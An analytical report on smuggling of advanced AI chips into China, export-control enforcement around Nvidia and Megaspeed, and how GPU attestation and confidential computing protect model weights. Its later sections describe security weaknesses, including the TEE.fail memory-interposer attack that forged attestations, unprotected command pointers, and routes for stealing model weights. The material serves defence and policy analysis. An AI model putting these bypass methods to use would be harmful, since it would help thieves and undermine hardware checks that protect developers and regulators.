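Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

Every smuggled chip leaves the lawful supply chain and then reaches a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving the supply chain and once from chips reaching users in China. For the first estimate, it collected cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news reports. These cases covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then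 increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25 per cent of the smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If, for example, 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and under 190,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling. It acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence which rate is right.

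For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal there, so resellers advertise and journalists can find them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips, and one seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 resellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the result because some users probably arrange their own smuggling without a reseller.

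| Estimate of computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 | Middle value (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

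The agreement among the figures in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI took much of its reseller method from a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk started from the same study. Some chips probably also appear in both of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI averaged those two estimates to get a combined range narrower than either, but the narrower range is justified only if their errors are largely independent. It is safer to conclude that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents than to rely on the middle value.

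The known cases are also very concentrated. Servers made by Supermicro account for 141,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. Large schemes are easier to detect, so the known cases may overstate their share of all smuggling. Still, most of the publicly alleged smuggling involved customers large enough for a vendor to examine individually.

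### The Supermicro prosecutions

American prosecutors allege that several people connected with Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, they sold the servers to a front company it calls Company-1, and brokers moved most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025. To account for this gap, Epoch AI assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

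In October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges against him, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw took part or that the scheme involved the full $2.5 billion.

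Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips were diverted, half of them B200s, which use more power than H100s. Even if every chip used only as much power as an H100, together they would need 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. If the allegation is true, anyone who had asked Company-1 where it would run the servers should have become suspicious. BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

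But the people best placed to ask that question worked for or with Supermicro, and prosecutors accuse some of them of running the scheme. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Those are also allegations. A company can guard against dishonest employees by having people outside the sales department approve large orders, and by comparing its records with those of the next company in the supply chain. Nvidia could, for instance, ask system makers for the serial numbers and destinations of the servers that contain its chips.

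The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that the US government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since the start of the Trump administration. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, stops in South-East Asia and relabelled goods. Some smaller cases have ended in admissions. For example, a plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips that Epoch AI lists as believed to have reached China.

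### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023. Bloomberg found that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. It bought some of the hardware directly from Nvidia and some from Aivres, a system maker. When Nvidia's inspectors visited Megaspeed's sites, they catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI based its figure for Megaspeed on the difference of 50,000 GPUs. The missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site the inspectors did not visit, so the difference does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

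The US government and Nvidia both had doubts about Megaspeed well before the public did. The Department of Justice's timeline begins in 2024, when the Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

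Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities first sought records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If Nvidia received that request, it had reason to look closely at Megaspeed about half a year before it stopped selling to the company.

The government's handling of the Megaspeed investigation is disputed. The *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department's investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. About a week later, the two departments published their timeline and said they were correcting inaccurate reports.

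In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" and said he thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. In 2025, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered that his earlier statement "was not a lie" because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

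He also told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed because Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He added that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed and had learned about some of them only from recent press reports. Nvidia had therefore sold billions of dollars' worth of equipment to a customer without knowing all of its affiliates.

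In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". That denial covers only what Nvidia believed, whereas the legal test also covers facts that a seller chose to ignore. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

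Two days earlier, Huang had given a closed interview to two House committees. He could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said Teter was responsible for checking customers. The committee's Republican majority, which is openly critical of Huang, wrote this summary, but the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, also said Huang now accepted that some chips had been diverted.

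Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang created a conflict of interest. He was in occasional contact with her from late 2023 until a few months before the interview, which covers most of the time Nvidia was supplying her company, Megaspeed. He told senators he had not volunteered the relationship to Nvidia's board. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe this and never gave her confidential information. Even if the relationship had no effect on sales, Nvidia's compliance staff should have known about it, so that someone independent of Huang could decide whether to keep supplying Megaspeed.

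On 8 December, five days after the Senate hearing, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment relevant to Huang's belief about Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired with other businessmen to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegation.

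### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips without importing them, for example by renting accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and sending its programs and data over the internet. The chips stay in the data centre, so customs officers have nothing to intercept and a visiting inspector will find every chip in place. Epoch AI leaves this kind of use out of its smuggling estimate and noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed it.

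Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting chips can be as good as owning them for a developer that wants to train a model. But renting is less dangerous than smuggling in one respect, because the operator can end a rental at any time, while a smuggled chip is hard for anyone outside China to recover.

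Cloud companies can identify who is using the hardware more easily than chip vendors can. They can ask a customer for company documents, check who pays the bill and see where connections come from. They can also use billing records to distinguish a company that rents 5,000 linked accelerators for two months from one that runs a small chatbot.

A cloud company cannot easily see who is behind its customer. A subsidiary in Singapore may have genuine local documents while its work comes from a parent in China, and a reseller may not name its own clients. Users can connect through a third country. A large customer can divide its work among several providers so that no provider sees all of it. A provider can learn little about a job's purpose from billing records, and if it inspected its customers' programs and data, it would lose customers who need secrecy for lawful reasons.

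In November 2026, the US extended its export controls to cover large rentals of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly.

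The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a leading training run.

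The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that an operator has linked to work as one. A Chinese company that rented smaller amounts from unrelated operators would therefore seem to fall outside it. Using such scattered sites would make it slow and difficult to train a single model, but would not hinder running a finished one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. To rely on this exemption, a cloud company has to find out what its customer is running, and that is the hardest thing for it to see.

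A data centre may also acquire its chips lawfully and take on Chinese customers later. The operator then needs the licence, and a vendor that had no reason to expect the change is not at fault. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A seller would now need a licence to supply a company like Megaspeed, so BIS would examine the buyer before the chips left rather than a year or more afterwards. But BIS will have many more applications to judge, and it can still approve a front company with convincing papers.

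### Nvidia's new compliance organisation

Before the hearings, Nvidia announced changes to how it checks customers. It is hiring a chief compliance officer and creating the post of vice-president of global intelligence. The chief compliance officer, also a new post, will report to both Huang and the board, and in early December Nvidia was looking for someone from outside the company, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The chief security officer and the vice-president of global intelligence will report to Huang. The board has also set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee.

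Nvidia will also require neoclouds from outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, so that BIS can audit where their chips are.

The direct line to the board is the most useful of these changes. Teter, who was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and government relations, previously reported to an executive with an undisclosed tie to a major customer. A compliance chief with access to the board can bypass such an executive. But while Nvidia has described the new reporting lines, it has not said whether the officer can block a suspicious sale that Huang or the sales staff want to make, or only document it.

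### Which warning signs a vendor could have acted on

Megaspeed's youth and rapid growth were weak warning signs on their own. Many neoclouds are only a few years old and have spent billions on chips, so a vendor that refused them all would turn away mostly honest customers. A mismatch between a customer's orders and its buildings is much stronger evidence, because few innocent explanations for it hold up over time. Nvidia could have compared Megaspeed's purchases with the equipment at its sites as the orders came in. It could also have held back each new delivery until inspectors confirmed that the previous one was installed and running.

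This would have been harder for the equipment that Megaspeed bought through Aivres and for the Supermicro servers sold to Company-1, because Nvidia did not make those sales. But Nvidia could still have required system makers to name their large final customers as a condition of supply. While chips are scarce, system makers have little choice but to accept such terms. The checks would slow Nvidia's sales and require more staff, and Nvidia might lose some orders to rivals with looser checks.

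The resistance that Nvidia's inspectors met was the clearest signal, and Nvidia acted on it by ending sales to Megaspeed, though no legal order required it to. But BIS agents visited Megaspeed the same month, and Nvidia had known since at least May that the Commerce Department was asking questions. Nobody outside Nvidia can yet tell whether the inspections or the government's interest influenced its decision more.

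Vendors cannot discover some facts about their customers on their own. Nvidia cannot demand bank records, compare purchases from several competing suppliers or ask Singapore's police for help. It also cannot find out by itself whether a customer's executive works for a foreign intelligence service. Governments can do all of this, but it helps vendors only if governments share what they learn.

Nvidia says that the US government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, BIS's public list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Nvidia says it also received no "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell an exporter privately that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats in Congress are now asking whether the government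 ever told Nvidia what it knew about Megaspeed. Investigators sometimes stay silent to avoid alerting a suspect, and Jensen Huang's contact with Alice Huang would have increased that risk. But if officials did stay silent, they let Nvidia keep selling to Megaspeed for months after the Commerce Department began to suspect it, when a single letter would have made each further shipment illegal without a licence.

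## How a chip proves what it is and keeps models encrypted in use

Nvidia sent inspectors to check how many GPUs Megaspeed had, but modern accelerators can also identify themselves over a network. In a process called attestation, a chip signs a statement of its identity, firmware and settings, which someone elsewhere can check without trusting the chip's owner. Cloud customers use attestation to confirm that they have rented a genuine GPU in a known state. AI developers use it for confidential computing, which keeps a model encrypted or isolated while it runs, even from the people who operate the machine. Some proposals for checking where chips are after a sale also use attestation.

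### How attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can make a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

Researchers from IBM and Ohio State University worked out how the process runs on Nvidia's H100, though Nvidia has left much of it undocumented (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). They report that Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor on the chip can read it.

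A signature from an unknown key would prove nothing, so Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Nvidia signs that certificate with a key that has its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate, which Nvidia signs with the same key it certifies. The H100's chain has five certificates. The verifier, the program that checks the chip, uses its own copy of the root certificate because a hacked driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

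The chip protects its firmware through secure boot. When the GPU starts, a small program fixed in the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the next, and so on until all the security processors are running. The fused key and the fixed program are the chip's root of trust, because every later check depends on them. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset, according to Nvidia's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

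Secure boot blocks firmware that Nvidia never signed. But an old release with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the verifier still needs to know which release the chip is running. The verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip must include in its signed report. Otherwise, an owner could record a good report and replay it after changing the firmware or selling the chip.

The reply contains measurements, which are hashes of the chip's firmware and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit. The H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component. The chip signs the report with an attestation key that it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a chip running different firmware would have a different key.

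The verifier then downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report. It checks Nvidia's signature on the reference file and compares the hashes. If any hash differs from the values Nvidia allows, the chip fails.

NVIDIA performs this comparison for customers through its Remote Attestation Service. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, sends each GPU's signed measurements there daily or whenever the operator asks, and shows the operator whether the chip passed. Fleet Intelligence does not check Hopper chips this way, but the H100, a Hopper chip, can still produce an attestation report in confidential mode.

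A mistake in the server's configuration can make a chip fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. Old firmware can still pass unless Nvidia has withdrawn its reference file or the customer requires a newer version, because the verifier fetches the file for whichever version the chip reports. Many customers lack the staff to set such rules and interpret the results. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84 per cent of respondents had trouble validating attestations and 75 per cent lacked the necessary skills.

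### What Nvidia can do as the certifier

Nvidia makes the keys, issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. Anyone who relies on attestation therefore relies on Nvidia, and this gives Nvidia some power over chips it has already sold.

Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate. If it learned which GPUs smugglers had taken to China, for example, it could revoke their certificates, and every verifier that checked with Nvidia would then reject them. Nvidia would need serial numbers from the system makers to identify those GPUs. The chips would still compute after revocation, so a cloud company whose customers demand attestation would lose business, but a developer training its own models on smuggled chips wouldn't need attestation.

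Nvidia could also refuse to give a customer or a country current reference values and revocation records. Nobody could then fully verify the affected GPUs, even if nothing was wrong with them. A long outage of Nvidia's servers would have the same effect, so a company that requires a successful check before starting a model depends on Nvidia for its own continued operation.

The most serious risk is that Nvidia could certify a key that is not inside a genuine chip, or sign firmware that leaks data and list its hash as correct. In either case, the verifier would report a pass. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to do this, because customers who found out would stop trusting its chips. But a thief who stole its signing keys could do the same, and a government might try to compel Nvidia to do it. A foreign government that distrusts the United States would have good reason to doubt a check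 that depends entirely on an American company.

Customers can remove part of this dependence by running the verifier themselves. Gu and colleagues describe such a verifier, which needs Nvidia only for revocation records and reference values. An independent verifier, such as an auditor or a public agency, could also produce its own reference values by reading the firmware's source code, building the firmware from it and calculating the hash. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. in which outside laboratories review firmware and tie their findings to its hash. Nvidia keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so a laboratory can review it only with Nvidia's cooperation.

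Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing under the Open Compute Project in 2022. Any company can copy its circuit design and startup code into its own chips, and anyone can search them for flaws or hidden functions. Caliptra also lets a chip's owner add a random secret after delivery. The chip derives another identity key from that secret, and the owner itself can certify this key. A vendor that had kept a copy of the factory secret could not imitate the chip under this new identity.

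An open design does not prove that the factory built the chip to that design and added nothing else. The vendor also still signs the firmware that runs on the rest of the chip. A certificate issued by the chip's owner can protect a cloud company against a dishonest vendor, but it would tell a government nothing if the government suspected the cloud company itself. That government would need the vendor's assurance or an independent inspection of the chip.

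### How confidential computing protects a model

Companies routinely encrypt model weights in storage and when sending them over a network. But a processor must decrypt the weights to use them, so anyone who controls the server's operating system can normally copy them from memory. That includes the cloud company's administrators and any hacker who has gained their privileges.

Confidential computing uses hardware to create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system cannot read. On an Nvidia server, the area has two parts. The main processor, from Intel or AMD, encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). The GPU blocks outside access to most of its own memory. Each part can also provide evidence of its state, which is called attestation.

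Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer can use this to run a model on someone else's machines. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The developer gives the cloud company only encrypted weights and keeps the key in a separate key service. When the virtual machine starts, it sends the key service an attestation covering the hardware and its loaded software. The key service compares both with the developer's list and releases the key only if they match. A copy of the weights is useless on any other machine because that machine never receives the key.

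The weights then travel from the main processor to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between them. An attacker could tap this connection, so the virtual machine and the GPU agree on temporary keys. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with one of these keys and puts them in a buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside its protected memory. An administrator who looks at the buffer sees only encrypted data.

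Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations differ mainly in how they treat traffic between GPUs.

| Path | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor to its memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor |
| Main processor to GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted through a shared buffer | Encrypted through a shared buffer, with direct encrypted access planned |
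| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper because encryption would have slowed it too much, according to Gu and colleagues. Anyone who can tap those links could read what the GPUs exchange. This is a serious gap for large models, which developers have to split across several GPUs.

Model weights are also unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs them in readable form to use them, and that access controls keep outsiders away. Reading the weights directly would require opening the chip's package and probing its memory. Nvidia does not claim to protect against such an attack, which would probably destroy the chip.

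### Where this fits among defences against theft

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND set out what a developer would need to do to stop increasingly capable thieves. RAND interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers. Level 5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states, but RAND judged this level impossible to reach at the time.

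Confidential computing first appears at Level 4, where it must meet three conditions. The protected environment must withstand physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the environment and never leave it. The environment may run only signed code that auditors have checked, and that code may output the model's answers but never the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider the technology ready for production. It also noted that GPUs at the time did not meet the condition on physical attacks.

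The code must be audited because attestation confirms only that the virtual machine loaded the expected program. If that program has a function for exporting the weights, the key service will still release the key to it. A dishonest engineer who got such a function past the auditors could steal the model from inside the protected environment.

RAND therefore treats confidential computing as one defence among many. Its Level 4 requires four independent layers of security, so that the weights stay safe if any one fails. Another Level 4 measure is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for instance 5 per cent of their size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. A thief would need 20 years to copy the model at that rate, but a popular chatbot sends out text much faster. RAND's experts disagreed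 about whether such limits were practical. Part of the appeal of confidential computing is that it does not restrict legitimate use in this way.

Confidential computing at the cloud company leaves many other ways to steal a model open. A report co-written by Irregular's chief executive identifies 38 ways to steal one, according to the company's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A thief can still bribe an employee, find a forgotten backup, or send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers.

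Since 2024, confidential computing has become an off-the-shelf product. RAND's later guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, lists versions from AMD, Intel, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on protecting cloud workloads this way, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026). The European standards body ETSI included confidential computing in its security requirements for AI data centres, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeated RAND's three conditions and suggested that developers of dangerous models might isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the developers' own staff could never read them directly.

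RAND has also extended its work to the methods developers use to build better models, and its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways these could leak. Unlike weights, which sit in one file, these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Chip vendors can do much less to protect them than to protect weights.

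### What the protection costs

Developers will not use confidential computing if it makes their chips much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the loss of speed on a server with eight B200 GPUs. The researchers ran each test twice on the same machine, with the same disks, model and GPUs, once with the protection on and once with it off, so any consistent difference should come from the protection. An early run without this control showed a loss of 16 per cent on a task that really lost 2 per cent, because earlier work had left the GPU in a faulty state. They then restarted the server before each test.

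| Task | Loss from confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, software adapted to confidential mode | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, large model, long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11 to 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

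Protection barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from communication, and on a single GPU much of it comes from the commands that the main processor sends. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it, because protected commands had to pass through an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds add up because a model produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token can require many commands.

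In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of the answer. The commands added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51, which cut output by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of commands that the processor submits all at once. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, the protected system took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when it sent the commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one graph.

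Standard software also loses time when it copies each new token back to the main processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode the software had to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU was busy only 57 per cent of the time rather than 74 per cent. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, which removed nearly all of this loss. The popular inference programs did not yet include the change, so an operator who simply switched on confidential mode would probably see the loss of 30 to 40 per cent.

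With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink reduced the speed of copying between them by 11 to 18 per cent, a slowdown that software cannot remove. Its effect depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. The large model's GPUs exchanged a lot of data at once when it read a prompt but little for each token of the answer, so on eight GPUs the loss was about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and only about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048. The figure of 1 to 3 per cent is realistic for a service that writes long answers, but too low for one that reads long documents and replies in a sentence.

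Training slows down more because GPUs exchange results throughout every step, and this traffic has to be encrypted. A 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 seconds without it. Switching to 8-bit numbers speeds up the arithmetic more than it reduces the traffic, so encryption takes up a larger share of each step.

These figures come from a single server, while a leading training run uses thousands. Confidential mode currently prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data going to another server must pass through the main processors and their encrypted buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour, and the slowdown for a leading training run could be much larger than 13 per cent.

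Encryption also slows the loading of a model. In their tests, data moved from the main processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it, so 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. The delay hardly matters if the model then stays on the GPU for days, but it matters a great deal if one GPU has to switch between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that a system switching between models on an H100 completed 45 to 70 per cent more work with the protection off. The system met a limit of 40 seconds per request for 70 per cent of requests without protection and 50 per cent with it.

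Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing slows systems down very little, but they published large performance losses as well as small ones and gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Their explanation is convincing because the delay they measured for a single command accounts for the slowdown they saw in a complete system. Their choice of workloads calls for more caution because the headline figures come from the conditions that suit confidential computing best.

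Besides reducing speed, confidential mode disables the tools that engineers use to time and profile work on the GPU, since an attacker could use them to learn about the protected data. According to NVIDIA, some CUDA functions do not work either. These limits would affect a research team that changes its code every day more than a company that runs one finished model for months.

### How well the protection holds

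Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, but Gu and colleagues examined the security of Nvidia's design. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to record what passed between the protected virtual machine and an H100, then viewed that traffic as a hostile administrator would see it.

In confidential mode, the GPU hid most of its controls from the server. The server could read values at about 8 per cent of the addresses for the GPU's settings in normal mode, but at only 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 addresses, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what all of these contain, so nobody outside the company can be sure that they are harmless.

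The main weakness was in the information around the encrypted data. Nvidia's driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left the pointers that show which command comes next in readable memory. An administrator could watch these pointers to learn what the GPU was doing, and might be able to change them to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The signal confirming that the GPU had erased old data was also unprotected, so an attacker might be able to forge it. The duration of some transfers revealed their size.

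None of this exposed a model's weights. But Gu and colleagues could not confirm that every transfer of the weights was protected, because the weights pass through the closed-source part of CUDA, which they could observe only from the outside. They did see it fetch the right encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts the weights. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended that it encrypt the surrounding information too.

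Closed designs make outside review slow and incomplete. Egan complains in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that hardware vendors and cloud companies are designing these protections with little input from other security experts. Vendors also have good reason to want outside review, because a hardware flaw can remain for the chip's whole life.

Physical attacks have done more damage. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the main processors that Nvidia's system depends on. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they put a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The attack works because an attacker can match encrypted values to the readable values they stand for and build up a dictionary (Intel, 2025). The researchers used it to extract Intel processors' attestation signing keys from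 machines that had every security update.

Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for a protected virtual machine that does not exist. The GPU's report is still genuine, but a remote developer depends on the main processor to show that the GPU belongs to a protected machine. The researchers were therefore able to pass Nvidia's attestation while running work on an unprotected GPU. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on older memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also works on DDR5, the type in current servers, and so affects the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

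Neither company plans to fix the problem. Intel answered that its technology is still not meant to prevent attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason and says that AMD will not provide a defence. The vendors' position is understandable, because stronger memory encryption would require changes to the processors and would probably slow them down, but it leaves RAND's condition on physical attacks unmet.

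How much physical attacks matter depends on who the likely attackers are. A developer that rents GPUs from a reputable cloud company mainly fears hackers who break in over the internet and so cannot attach a device to a memory slot. Guards, cameras and locked racks can deal with most of the remaining risk. The developer can also restrict its key service to particular machines in buildings it has inspected, so that a key stolen from another server is useless.

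A government checking up on a chip's owner is in a much weaker position, because the owner has the machine, unlimited time and no guards to avoid. If the owner is willing to tamper with its own hardware, the government cannot rely on attestation from current servers without also inspecting or sealing them. Such an owner could also exploit flaws in the vendor's firmware without any special equipment.

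### What a valid attestation leaves unknown

Even a perfect attestation covers only what the hardware can measure. A GPU's report identifies the chip and its firmware but not the program the chip is running. The main processor's report can identify the software that a virtual machine loaded at startup, if the verifier already knows that software's hash. Neither report shows what a model is for. A biologist developing vaccines and one developing weapons could use the same training program on the same chips and produce identical attestations, even though their data and their use of the results differ.

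Confidential computing can make misuse harder to notice. It hides customers' data and programs from the cloud company, which can then look for misuse only in billing records, network traffic and power use. Honest customers such as hospitals and banks want this privacy, but it would also help a dishonest customer hide misuse. Cloud companies that offer confidential computing therefore have to rely more on checking who their customers are.

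Developers could use the same technology to prove certain facts without revealing everything. Suppose a cloud company has to confirm that a Chinese customer is running only a commercial recommender system, which the November 2026 export rule exempts. The customer could agree to run an audited program, and the cloud company could use attestation to check that the virtual machine had loaded it. Another program could count the computation in a training run and sign the total for a regulator. Someone would have to write and audit such programs, and the customer would have to accept them.

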